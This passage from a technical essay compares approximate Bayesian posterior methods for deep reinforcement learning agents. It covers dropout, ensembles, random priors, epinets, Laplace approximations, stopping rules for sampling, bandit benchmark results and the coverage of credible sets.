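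That experiment shows that drawing weights is practical at this scale, but it is not evidence that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. If the loss were a negative log-likelihood averaged over N observations, Bayes' rule would require λ = N. Here the loss is a reinforcement learning objective, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues use λ to control exploration. They mention 10⁹ as a common value, while their training set held about 17,000 problems. Raising λ a hundredfold makes every σ ten times smaller without adding any data.

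The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and takes the inverse covariance from the second derivatives of U there, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where U curves sharply. It describes only one mode, and it can be badly wrong if the shape of U changes a short distance away. The full matrix would take up the 200 terabytes mentioned earlier, so practitioners keep only the diagonal or blocks of it, or apply the method only to the last layer. Even with these simplifications, *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) found that methods based on second derivatives scale poorly with network size, as does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

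A last-layer method treats the rest of the network as a fixed function that turns a state s into features φ(s). The value of an action is then linear in the last layer's weights, Q(s, a) = φ(s)ᵀw_a, and the closed formula for linear regression applies. If Φ stacks the features of the states in which the agent took action a, σ² is the noise variance and τ² the prior variance, the posterior covariance of w_a is

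( ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/τ² )⁻¹

With 512 features, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries and fits in about half a megabyte. Bayesian deep Q-networks, which Azizzadenesheli, Brunskill and Anandkumar proposed in 2018, keep one such Gaussian for each action. The agent draws last-layer weights from these Gaussians for Thompson sampling, while ordinary training continues to update the features.

The formula is exact only if the features are right and the targets are real measurements of Q. If the network maps an icy road and a wet road to the same features because its training never required it to distinguish them, the variance will be as low on ice as on the wet road, however little ice the agent has seen. The targets are also bootstrapped, so the regression understates uncertainty, as in the earlier example of a thousand visits.

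### Dropout, ensembles and random priors

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability during training, using a new random mask each time. Engineers ordinarily turn it off for prediction, but if it stays on, repeated passes give different answers, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. Deep PILCO drew its dynamics models this way, with one mask per particle. The method needs no extra memory and hardly any extra training. But the designer sets the dropout rate, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows in a lemma that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

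The networks in a deep ensemble start training from different random weights and tend to end up in different modes of the posterior, whereas a single Gaussian covers only one. In a bootstrapped ensemble, like the one in PETS, each network also trains on its own random sample of the data. Bootstrapped DQN, the agent that Osband and colleagues build on, uses such an ensemble for Thompson sampling. In their implementation, each transition has a 50% chance of entering any given network's training data.

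Each network in that agent also computes its targets from its own estimates, which fixes much of the problem in the thousand-visits example. If three networks value the next state s′ at 30, 50 and 70, their targets for the action that leads from s to s′ are 28, 46 and 64, so nearly all of the disagreement at s′ passes back to s. Training every network on the same frozen target of 46 would erase it.

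Deep ensembles multiply the storage, training time and prediction time of a single network, and *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) lists all three as limits. An ensemble also gives every network equal weight, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it, and contains no variation within a mode. Sommer and Rügamer consider ensembles a strong baseline, but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Another drawback of the bootstrap is that all its variation comes from observed data. Researchers have looked for ways to restore a prior, including in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026).

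Without a prior, the networks in an ensemble can all agree about states the agent has never visited. For example, if the agent has never received a reward, every network can learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues pair each network with a second one whose random weights stay fixed, and train the first until the sum of their outputs fits the data. The trainable network cancels the random one where data exist, but the random functions usually keep the ensemble's predictions different elsewhere.

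In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact posterior draws, provided that the data also receive the right random noise. The case of one weight θ and one observation y shows why. Let the noise variance be σ², and let the prior have mean 0 and variance τ². Draw a perturbed observation ỹ with mean y and variance σ², draw θ̃ from the prior, and choose θ to minimise

(ỹ − θ)² + (σ²/τ²)(θ̃ − θ)²

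The solution is θ = (τ²ỹ + σ²θ̃)/(τ² + σ²). Its mean, τ²y/(τ² + σ²), and its variance, τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), equal the posterior mean and variance. With σ² = τ² = 1, the variance is 0.5. Perturbing only the observation or only the prior value would give a variance of 0.25.

The result no longer holds for nonlinear networks, and Osband and colleagues present it as a sanity check. Their main test in 2018 was a task with N steps in which only one of 2ᴺ action sequences earns a reward and every step towards it carries a small penalty. They tested up to N = 60 with 20 networks. Of the three bootstrapped agents they compared, only the one with fixed random networks performed well as N grew.

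Ensembles large enough to give hundreds of draws are rarely practical. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) observe that most have ten networks or fewer. They define a more general kind of network, f(x, z), that takes a random index z as well as the input x. Each value of z selects one function, and the variation across these functions represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case in which z identifies one of its networks.

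To reduce computation, they add a small network, the epinet, to a large base network. The epinet takes the base network's internal features and the index z as inputs, and part of it consists of fixed random functions like those above. Each further draw uses a new z and reruns only the epinet. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, a base network with an epinet had fewer parameters than two ensemble members but outperformed an ensemble of 100 at predicting the labels of several images jointly. The epinet does not represent a distribution over the base network's weights, so it falls outside the usual definition of a Bayesian neural network. For linear models with Gaussian noise, however, its predictions approach the exact posterior as the dimension of z grows.

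### The costs side by side

The table's units are based on one ordinary network, with T for training it, M for storing its weights and F for one forward pass. S is the number of draws, and K is the number of networks in an ensemble. Entries without a source are rough estimates derived from the algorithms.

| Method | Training | Memory | S draws at one input | What it approximates or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
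| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Full-data gradient at every simulated step; often many times T | S × M | S × F | Exact in the long run; a finite chain can miss modes |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | T, plus about T more per chain (Sommer and Rügamer) | S × M | S × F | Errors from step size and batch noise; may miss modes |
| Mean-field variational inference | About T with IVON | 2M | S × F | No correlations; one mode |
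| Dropout | About T | M | S × F | Spread depends on the chosen dropout rate |
| Diagonal Laplace | T, plus a pass over the data for curvature | 2M | S × F | No correlations; one mode, with its shape taken from a single point |
| Last-layer Gaussian | T, plus a small matrix inversion | Slightly above M | F, plus S small products | Treats the features as known |
| Deep or bootstrapped ensemble | K × T | K × M | K × F, with at most K distinct draws | No spread within modes; equal weights |
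| Ensemble with random priors | Somewhat above K × T | Up to 2K × M | Up to 2K × F, with at most K distinct draws | Exact only for linear models with Gaussian noise |
| Epinet | Slightly above T | Slightly above M | F, plus S small passes | Not a posterior over the base network's weights |

Thompson sampling needs the least computation at decision time, because following a single draw takes about one forward pass per action. Pessimism and fallback rules depend on the spread across draws, so each check requires evaluating all S draws.

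### Keeping the posterior current

A classifier's posterior can be computed once and reused, but a learning agent's posterior goes out of date because new transitions arrive at every step and the targets for old transitions change with the value estimates. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) describes this problem in the simplest case, where an agent repeatedly chooses between actions that have no later consequences. Each new reward changes the posterior, so the agent must run a new phase of sampling, using the reward history to compute the gradients. If each phase takes 100 gradient steps, 10,000 actions require a million steps. Starting each phase from the previous draw shortens it, but if the sampler has not converged to the current posterior, the error carries over to the next phase.

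Deep reinforcement learning agents rarely run the sampler to convergence. *Priors Matter* (2025) runs ten chains in parallel, picks one network at the start of each training batch and uses it to choose actions for several steps. The agent in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) updates after every interaction, using 128 stored transitions and 20 random indices, which gives 2,560 transition-index pairs per update. An epinet reduces the computation because the large base network processes each transition only once for all 20 indices.

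Planning multiplies the computation again. Suppose an agent like PETS scores 500 candidate action sequences, each 30 steps long, with 20 particles per sequence. It evaluates a network 300,000 times before taking one action. If it acts ten times a second, it needs three million evaluations a second. If the hardware can't run that many, the designer must cut the particles, the horizon or the number of candidates.

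### How many draws are enough?

Cutting the number of draws is risky when the danger is rare. If a hazard appears in 5% of the posterior, five independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. The agent needs 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but an ensemble of five networks provides only five, even when the agent is uncertain. Sommer and Rügamer note that estimating a mean generally takes fewer draws than estimating the probability of a rare outcome.

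Two papers from 2026 replace a fixed number of draws with a stopping rule. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2026) uses held-out data to decide when to stop collecting draws in the sampling stage. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, October 2026) addresses the prediction stage, where easy inputs should need fewer draws than ambiguous ones.

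Their method works on classification. For a fixed input, every draw from the approximate posterior gives a list of class probabilities, and μ denotes the average list over infinitely many draws. After each draw, the algorithm updates an interval for every class. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain μ at every number of draws simultaneously. This is stronger than an ordinary confidence interval, whose error rate climbs if someone checks it after each draw and stops at a convenient moment. Denoodt and Hess derive three stopping rules from it:

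- To select a class, stop when the leader's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other class.
- To estimate all the probabilities, stop when every estimate is within a chosen distance ε of both ends of its interval.
- To test a threshold q, stop when some class has a lower bound of at least q, or when every upper bound is below q.

They tested only class selection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they used a diagonal Laplace approximation over all the weights of a trained network, with α = 0.05 and a cap of 200 draws. Over 1,000 test images, the adaptive rule averaged 48.6 draws per image, and its answers matched those from a separate reference set of 1,000 draws on 99.8% of images. Using a fixed number of draws for every image required 136 per image for the same agreement. The adaptive rule took 0.253 seconds per image, including the time to compute the intervals,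 compared with 0.566 seconds for the fixed number. The adaptive rule reached a decision on 89.9% of images, and all of those decisions matched the reference.

The probability in the guarantee is over the random draws, with the input, the data and the approximate posterior held fixed. With probability at least 95%, if the rule stops, it returns the class with the highest average probability under that approximation. The guarantee holds for each image separately, so an average of up to 50 wrong selections in 1,000 images would be consistent with it. It does not apply to the 10.1% of images that reached the cap.

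It also does not bound the distance between the approximation and the exact posterior, or the probability that the selected class is the true one. The trained network had a test accuracy of 79.26%. If the averaged predictions are about as accurate, roughly one image in ten received a certified class that was wrong, even if every unresolved image is counted as a mistake.

The threshold rule is the closest to a safety check. If the classes were "collision" and "no collision", an agent could use it to decide whether the average predicted probability of a collision exceeds a limit. Denoodt and Hess measured about 4 milliseconds per draw, and at that speed a controller that acts ten times a second has time for about 24 draws per action. Faster hardware would allow more draws and make the average more precise. But if the approximate posterior puts the probability of a collision at 1% when the true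 figure is 10%, more draws will only bring the estimate closer to 1%.

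## How good are the approximations, and do their errors change decisions?

Drawing more samples from an approximate posterior does not correct errors in the approximation. For dropout and variational inference, part of the error can be derived with short proofs. Measuring the rest requires a reference posterior, and one group used enough computation to produce a good one for networks of moderate size. These errors matter more for an agent than for a classifier because the agent uses its posterior to choose which data to collect next.

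### What dropout and mean-field networks leave out

The lemma on dropout by Osband and colleagues follows from the training objective. Dropout training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ loss(x, y, θ, m) + R(θ) ]

where m is a random mask, R is a penalty on large weights, and the expectation runs over masks and over examples drawn from the dataset. Duplicating the dataset does not change the average over examples, so the same θ minimises the objective. The designer fixed the distribution of masks in advance, so that stays the same too. The spread of predictions depends on nothing else.

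Suppose a network has a single unit that dropout switches off half the time, and is trained with squared error and no penalty on measurements that average 10. Its best output is 10 when the unit is on, and its output is 0 when the unit is off. The standard deviation of its output is therefore 5, whether it trains on ten measurements or ten million. With noise variance 1 and a flat prior, the standard deviation of the exact posterior for the mean would fall from 0.32 to 0.0003 over the same range. A larger network would have a smaller spread under dropout, but the spread would still not depend on the number of measurements.

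Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived. It keeps the penalty's weight fixed relative to the average loss, whereas Bayes' rule would weaken the penalty as data accumulate. With a weakening penalty, duplicating the data would change θ but not the rate at which masks switch units off. A designer can also tune the dropout rate, or use concrete dropout to learn it from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that a learned rate improves the approximation as the amount of data approaches infinity, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast this happens or how close the result comes to exact inference.

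A learned rate also does not fix the fault in the earlier example of a thousand visits, where uncertainty about the next state's value failed to pass back. Their second lemma proves that many variational agents share it. Suppose the next state's value Y is Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and the move to it involves no reward or discounting. These agents fit an independent Gaussian X, with mean μ and variance σ², by minimising

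E[ (X − Y)² ] = (μ − 50)² + σ² + 20²

The minimum is at μ = 50 and σ = 0, even though the Gaussian family contains the right answer, σ = 20.

Mean-field variational inference has a further weakness. Foong, Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that it can leave a network overconfident between separated clusters of data, a finding that *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* cites as a reason to look for alternatives. A simplified network shows how independence between weights can cause this. Let the hidden units be fixed and of the common kind that outputs either zero or a positive linear function of the input. Let only the output weights be random, with independent variances v₁, v₂ and so on. If φᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, the variance of the prediction at x is

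Var f(x) = v₁φ₁(x)² + v₂φ₂(x)² + …

Each term is convex, meaning that between any two inputs it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. The sum is therefore convex too. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. Correlated weights can avoid this limit because the correlations can cancel the variance at the clusters and leave it in the gap.

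In the Dirichlet process paper, Sumit Vashishtha ran a test of this kind in two dimensions. Vashishtha trained the networks on 300 points in a ring, then measured their epistemic uncertainty on the ring and in the empty middle, using nats (a unit of information). A variational network scored 0.09 on the ring and 0.07 in the middle, so it was slightly more certain where it had no data. A score of 0.07 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, while the true function ranges from −1 to 1 across the middle. Dropout rose from 0.16 on the ring to 0.36 in the middle, and an ensemble rose from 0.06 to 0.29. Vashishtha's own method scored 1.41 in the middle, but its prior had placed widely scattered artificial data there. The comparison included no exact posterior, so it does not establish how uncertain the methods should have been in the middle.

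### A reference posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with full-data gradients on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors. Their main networks were a 20-layer image classifier and a smaller network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained without data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops and flips) because augmented data have no clear likelihood.

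On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each draw took 70,248 gradient steps, each computed over all 40,960 training images. Three chains each discarded 50 draws and kept 240, so producing 720 networks took about 61 million passes over the data.

Even this run did not fully converge. A standard diagnostic compares the variance across chains with the variance within each chain and is close to 1 when they match. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, but very large for some weights. The chains made similar predictions from different regions of weight space. One long chain also represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones, so for classifiers of this size, missing some modes may matter less than the posterior's geometry suggests.

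On ordinary test data, the reference had better accuracy and likelihood than a single network, an ensemble of 50, stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling and mean-field variational inference. The predictive distributions of the methods that needed less computation differed noticeably from the reference. Ensembles came about as close to it as standard Langevin sampling did, and closer than variational inference, so an ensemble can approximate the posterior better than a method derived directly from Bayes' rule.

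The ranking reversed when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst of all the methods on these images, and at high intensities even a single ordinary network outperformed it. So an approximation can be closer to the posterior and still predict worse away from the training data, and some of the errors in the methods that need less compute improved their predictions here.

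The reference posterior was slightly better than an ensemble at recognising images from another dataset. It scored 0.857 against 0.853 on photographs from other classes and 0.881 against 0.853 on house numbers, where 1 is again perfect. A specialised detector scored 0.882 and 0.991, so it was a better option for a designer who only wants to detect unfamiliar images, despite the very large amount of computation the posterior required.

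### The cold-posterior dispute

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had questioned whether the exact posterior was worth approximating at all. They raised it to a power,

p_T(w | D) ∝ ( p(D | w) p(w) )^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is "cold", meaning more sharply concentrated. For a Gaussian posterior, the temperature simply multiplies the variance. In the earlier car example, T = 0.5 would reduce the epistemic standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.18 metres, below the 0.2-metre threshold for the fallback.

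Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks using the exact posterior (temperature T = 1) predicted worse than a single trained network. Lowering the temperature, which makes the posterior more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, improved their predictions a great deal. This suggests a problem with the prior or the likelihood, and they suspected the usual Gaussian prior.

Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with the same kinds of network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at T = 1 outperformed both single networks and ensembles. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of any temperature they tried, although colder posteriors had slightly better calibration. They then reran the inference code of Wenzel and colleagues and found that the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared without data augmentation. They argue that augmentation effectively gives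 the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so the posterior at T = 1 is too wide and lowering the temperature compensates.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors in general. It does not resolve whether they need them when trained with data augmentation, which is common for image models, because Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation with their sampler to future work. They also found that cooling made the reference much more robust to corrupted images, so the best temperature depends on the data a network will be used on. A designer who chooses T by test accuracy also changes how readily an agent's uncertainty triggers a fallback.

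### When the posterior chooses the data

Contextual bandits are a simple setting for studying how approximation errors affect decisions. In each round the agent observes a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no later consequences. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, point out that the distance between an approximate and an exact posterior can mislead here. An agent may settle on a poor action early and collect so much data on it that the two posteriors agree about that action, while both stay close to the prior for all the others. The distance is then small even though the agent has already lost a lot of reward.

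They compared about fifty versions of linear and neural-network agents, most of them using Thompson sampling, on eight real datasets converted into bandits. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and by default trained briefly after every 20 decisions. They ran each experiment 50 times, with the data in a new order each time. For three of the datasets, the table gives cumulative regret under default settings as a percentage of the regret from random choices.

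| Method | Mean rank across datasets | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian linear regression | 13.9 | 2.37 | 7.34 | 34.00 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 22.0 | 2.22 | 0.91 | 29.91 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 22.4 | 5.60 | 0.65 | 26.23 |
| Plain network with some random actions | 23.6 | 4.97 | 2.13 | 27.42 |
| Plain network, always its best guess | 28.7 | 6.68 | 2.85 | 27.74 |
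| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.57 | 2.35 | 30.65 |
| Mean-field variational network | 39.8 | 3.57 | 12.61 | 58.19 |

The linear model had the best average rank even though it cannot represent a curved relationship. A plain network with no uncertainty estimate ranked above dropout and variational inference. Settings also mattered a lot. Tuning the variational network on Statlog reduced its regret on that dataset from 12.61 to 1.86.

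To find out why variational inference did badly, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, where a formula gives the best mean-field Gaussian exactly. The trained approximation improved with more training between decisions but never matched the one given by the formula. In these tests, incomplete optimisation did far more damage than replacing the exact posterior with the mean-field one, which assumes independent weights.

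How an approximation discards correlations also matters. In the earlier example of two strongly correlated weights, the mean-field Gaussian is overconfident because it shrinks both variances. Keeping the variances at 1 and deleting the correlation instead overstates uncertainty about the sum. Its standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 1.41, and many draws are models that the data have already ruled out. In one set of linear agents, regret on Statlog was 7.64 with the full posterior, 7.53 with the mean-field version and 51.29 with the correlations deleted. Deleting the correlations gave a regret of 95.48 on Covertype, barely better than random choices. Overconfidence did little damage in these tasks because they rewarded quick commitment to a good action, but that does not protect an agent that relies on the same posterior to avoid hazards.

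Riquelme and colleagues also designed a task called the wheel bandit, in which agents that explore too little do badly. Contexts are random points in a disc. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0 near the centre, but in an outer ring one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives 50. If the ring starts at 95% of the radius, fewer than one context in ten falls in it. The last-layer agent probably did best, with a little over a tenth of the regret of plain networks and the dropout and ensemble agents built on them. The networks in the ensemble mostly ranked the safe action highest, so the agent kept choosing it.

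Vashishtha reports nearly the opposite for a similar wheel. Over 1,500 steps and five seeds, the last-layer agent had a regret of 9,592, compared with 6,895 for a network with random exploration and 4,309 for an ensemble with random priors. The two studies used different rewards and implementations, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. A ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence about how these methods will explore elsewhere.

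### A small error that never goes away

Phan and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling can suffer linear regret, meaning its average loss per round does not shrink over time, even when the inference error stays below a constant. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) build on this result in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*. They measure the error with an α-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case.

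For example, suppose an agent knows that action B pays exactly 0. Action A pays 0.5 on average, but the agent's prior for that average is Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Under the exact posterior, A has a 2.3% chance of being better, so Thompson sampling tries A about once in the first 44 rounds, and the result makes it more likely to try A again.

Now suppose the approximation cuts off the part of the posterior in which A is better and rescales the rest. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior is only −ln(0.977), or about 0.023. But the agent never tries A, so it gets no data about A and the divergence stays at 0.023. After 10,000 rounds the agent has lost 5,000 units of reward.

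The KL divergence in the other direction is infinite in this example, because the approximation gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the exact posterior. Huang and colleagues therefore require bounds on two different α-divergences, and show that one is not enough. They study bandits whose expected reward is linear in d unknown parameters. With both bounds, the regret of Thompson sampling over T rounds grows no faster than d^(3/2) √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is the same as with exact inference, but the constants are larger.

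Mazumdar and colleagues had earlier used Langevin sampling so that the inference error shrinks as data accumulate. Variational inference may not allow this, because its bias can persist however much data arrives. For a neural network, nobody can check a bound on the distance between the approximation and the exact posterior, because the exact posterior is unknown. An ensemble of five networks resembles the example in that it gives no probability to any function outside its five.

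### Why joint predictions matter

Most tests of uncertainty, including the accuracy and calibration measures in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, score predictions one input at a time, but decisions often depend on several predictions together. Suppose a model gives each of a road's ten stretches a 10% chance of being icy. If the stretches all freeze or stay clear together, the chance of a trip without ice is 90%. If they freeze independently, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Scoring each stretch separately would not distinguish a model that predicts the first case from one that predicts the second.

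The value of exploring also differs. Finding the first stretch clear means that the rest are clear if the stretches freeze together, but tells us nothing about the others if they freeze independently. To distinguish such models, a test must score the probability a model gives to a whole list of outcomes, which is why Osband, Wen and colleagues compared their epinet with large ensembles on several labels jointly.

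### DeepSea and a prior on the data

DeepSea tests whether an agent can commit to one hypothesis for long enough to check it. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, either left or right. Each step right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The only positive reward, 1, is in the bottom right corner, and the agent must go right on all N steps of an episode to reach it. The environment also randomizes which of the two actions moves right in each row. Random actions succeed with probability 2⁻ᴺ, about one in a million for N = 20 and one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50.

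In 2018, Osband and colleagues used a task of this form to show the value of adding fixed random networks to an ensemble. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* introduces DP-DQN, an agent that tries to get the same benefit from a single network. DP-DQN puts the prior on the distribution that generates the transitions instead of on the weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions. Its base distribution generates artificial transitions, and a number α sets how many real observations the prior counts for. After n real transitions, a posterior draw is a randomly weighted mixture of real and artificial data, with an expected artificial share of α/(α + n). A network trained on that mixture serves as one draw of the value function.

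In each episode, DP-DQN:

1. generates 50 artificial transitions between random states, with rewards spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and gives them random weights;
2. trains the network on a mixture of these and stored real transitions, for half as many gradient steps as the episode has moves;
3. freezes the network and takes its best action at every step of the episode.

At N = 20, DP-DQN solved the task in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average. An ensemble of 20 networks with 20 fixed random networks needed 5,210 episodes. An ordinary value network, a last-layer Bayesian network and DP-DQN without artificial data did not solve the task in any run. The last-layer network's failure is consistent with the earlier example of features that do not distinguish icy roads from wet ones. At N = 50, DP-DQN solved the task after an average of 1,925 episodes over six runs.

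The speed is impressive, but DP-DQN probably does not sample the posterior it is meant to sample. If n counted every transition, the artificial share at α = 3 would fall below 1% after 20 episodes of 20 steps, usually long before the agent found the reward. Vashishtha therefore replaces n with a counter that grows with the network's prediction errors, so transitions the network already predicts well add little to it. This keeps the agent exploring, but the weight on the prior no longer follows from Bayes' rule. The network also probably does not fit each mixture fully, because it trains for only ten gradient steps at N = 20.

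The choice of artificial rewards matters even more. Their average of 0.5 is a thousand times the penalty for a step at N = 20, so the agent is strongly optimistic about anything it has not tried. When Vashishtha used artificial rewards with mean zero, DP-DQN never solved the task at that size. When he replaced each artificial reward with the largest of ten such draws, it solved the task in every run. The experiments therefore support optimism at least as much as this way of representing uncertainty.

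Results on other tasks are mixed. In one chain task, DP-DQN had 77.5% less regret than the ensemble, but its artificial data assigned an average reward of 1 to the correct action and 0 to the wrong one. In RiverSwim, where the agent can collect a small reward nearby or swim against a current to a large one, DP-DQN needed about 27 episodes, while posterior sampling over the environment's dynamics needed 7. These results all come from one paper by an independent researcher, who published the code but has not proved a regret bound. The comparison would be more convincing if other groups replicated it and gave the competing methods the same optimistic rewards.

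When the artificial rewards averaged −1, the agent in RiverSwim stayed with the small nearby reward in 80% of runs. The algorithm was otherwise the same, so whether the agent approached or avoided unfamiliar states depended largely on a number its designer chose before the agent collected any data.

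## Would the exact posterior contain the truth as often as it claims?

Even samples from the exact posterior would depend on the prior. If the true environment were a random draw from that prior, a 95% credible set would contain the truth exactly 95% of the time. But for one particular environment, coverage can be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

As before, θ is the unknown quantity and S(D) is the credible set, here at 95%. Write c(θ) for its coverage when the truth is θ. Let 1[θ ∈ S(D)] equal 1 when the set contains θ and 0 otherwise. The average of c(θ) over the prior is

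∫ c(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫∫ 1[θ ∈ S(D)] p(D | θ) p(θ) dD dθ

Bayes' rule lets us replace p(D | θ) p(θ) with p(θ | D) p(D), which gives

∫ ( ∫ 1[θ ∈ S(D)] p(θ | D) dθ ) p(D) dD = ∫ 0.95 p(D) dD = 0.95

The inner integral is the posterior probability of the set, which is 0.95 for every dataset by construction. The proof works for any sample size and any model, including a neural network.

This identity provides a test of approximate posteriors. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) applies it to 4,096 test pairs of parameters and data, counting how often the sets contain the parameters. If the pairs come from the same prior and simulator as the posterior, the test can expose a bad approximation but not a bad prior. It can also miss a useless posterior, because an agent that ignored its data and always reported the central 95% of its prior would pass.

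The identity doesn't fix the coverage at any single truth. The average would be 95% if coverage were 100% for 95% of truths and zero for the rest. A simple example shows how uneven it can be. Let the prior for θ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sample mean x̄ have variance 1 around θ. The posterior then has mean x̄/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% credible interval is x̄/2 ± 1.386. Writing x̄ = θ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, the interval contains θ when z is within 2.772 of θ. Coverage is therefore

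c(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772)

where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability.

| True value θ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval | Prior probability of a truth at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 32% |
| 2 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.006% |

The prior pulls the centre of the interval halfway to zero. This raises coverage when the true value is near zero and lowers it when the true value is far away, but distant values are so rare under the prior that they barely affect average coverage. The interval x̄ ± 1.96, which doesn't use the prior, has 95% coverage for every true value but is 41% wider.

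### When data outweigh the prior

More measurements fix the poor coverage in this example. With n measurements of variance 1, the posterior mean is n/(n + 1) times the sample mean, so the pull towards zero weakens as n grows. If the truth is 4, coverage rises from 11% with one measurement to 79% with ten, 93% with a hundred and 95% with a thousand.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this. It applies to smooth models with a finite number of parameters and a large sample, as Freedman (1999) explains in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*. The posterior becomes approximately Gaussian, and its spread around its mean matches the spread of the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable) around the truth over repeated datasets. A 95% credible set then contains the truth in about 95% of those datasets. Roughly,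 this happens because the log-likelihood has one term per observation and keeps growing with the sample, while the log prior stays the same size.

The usual versions of the theorem also require that the model include the truth, that the prior put some probability near it, and that different parameters predict different data. When these conditions hold, an engineer who fits three friction coefficients to 5,000 measurements seldom needs to worry about the prior. Freedman warns that data outweigh the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. But a neural network can have far more weights than observations, and many settings of the weights give the same function.

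### Why flexible models are different

Freedman's example has infinitely many unknown numbers, β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, which can be thought of as the sizes of finer and finer wiggles in a curve. The data contain a measurement of each βᵢ with noise variance 1/n, where n is the sample size. Suppose the prior variance of βᵢ is 1/i², so that finer wiggles tend to be smaller under the prior.

With 10,000 observations, the noise variance is 1/10,000, which equals the prior variance of the hundredth coefficient, so the prior and the data have equal weight for that coefficient, as in the example with one measurement. With a million observations, the same is true of the thousandth coefficient. More data determine the coarse wiggles, but there are always finer ones for which the prior matters as much as the data.

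A credible ball contains every curve within some distance of the posterior mean. Freedman shows that some of what looks like random error under the posterior is a fixed bias when the truth is fixed. By his formulas, with prior variances of 1/i², this bias accounts for one eighth of the variance of the squared distance. The bias keeps drifting as n grows, and for almost every truth drawn from the prior it eventually exceeds any multiple of the posterior spread, in both directions. Cox had already derived the consequence for coverage in curve fitting. He had hoped to find good coverage, but wrote in an early report, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, that this result was "false in about the worst possible way". His 1993 paper, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, shows that for almost every curve drawn from the prior, coverage falls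 below any positive level infinitely often as n increases.

This does not contradict the average of 95%, because the poorly covered curves change with n. At any given large sample size, Cox finds coverage of at least 95% for most curves drawn from the prior. In Freedman's example with variances of 1/i², about 62% of curves have at least 95% coverage, and a curve whose bias is two standard deviations above average still has coverage of about 84%. The swings in Cox's analysis also grow only like the square root of log log n, so slowly that, for truths typical of the prior, coverage near zero would not occur at realistic sample sizes.

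Truths that are not typical of the prior are a more practical concern. Suppose the ith coefficient has size 2/i for every i, twice its prior standard deviation, which would not be very surprising for any single coefficient. With 10,000 observations, the credible ball has a radius of about 0.133, but the posterior mean is typically 0.198 from the truth, so coverage is practically zero. With a million observations, the posterior mean is typically only 0.063 from the truth, but the ball still misses because its radius has shrunk to 0.040.

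A designer might notice that the well-measured coefficients are twice as large as expected and widen the prior. Cox suggests that estimating the prior's scale from the data may avoid his negative result. Doing so would help in this example because the fine coefficients follow the same pattern as the coarse ones, but the data could not confirm that pattern for coefficients too fine to measure.

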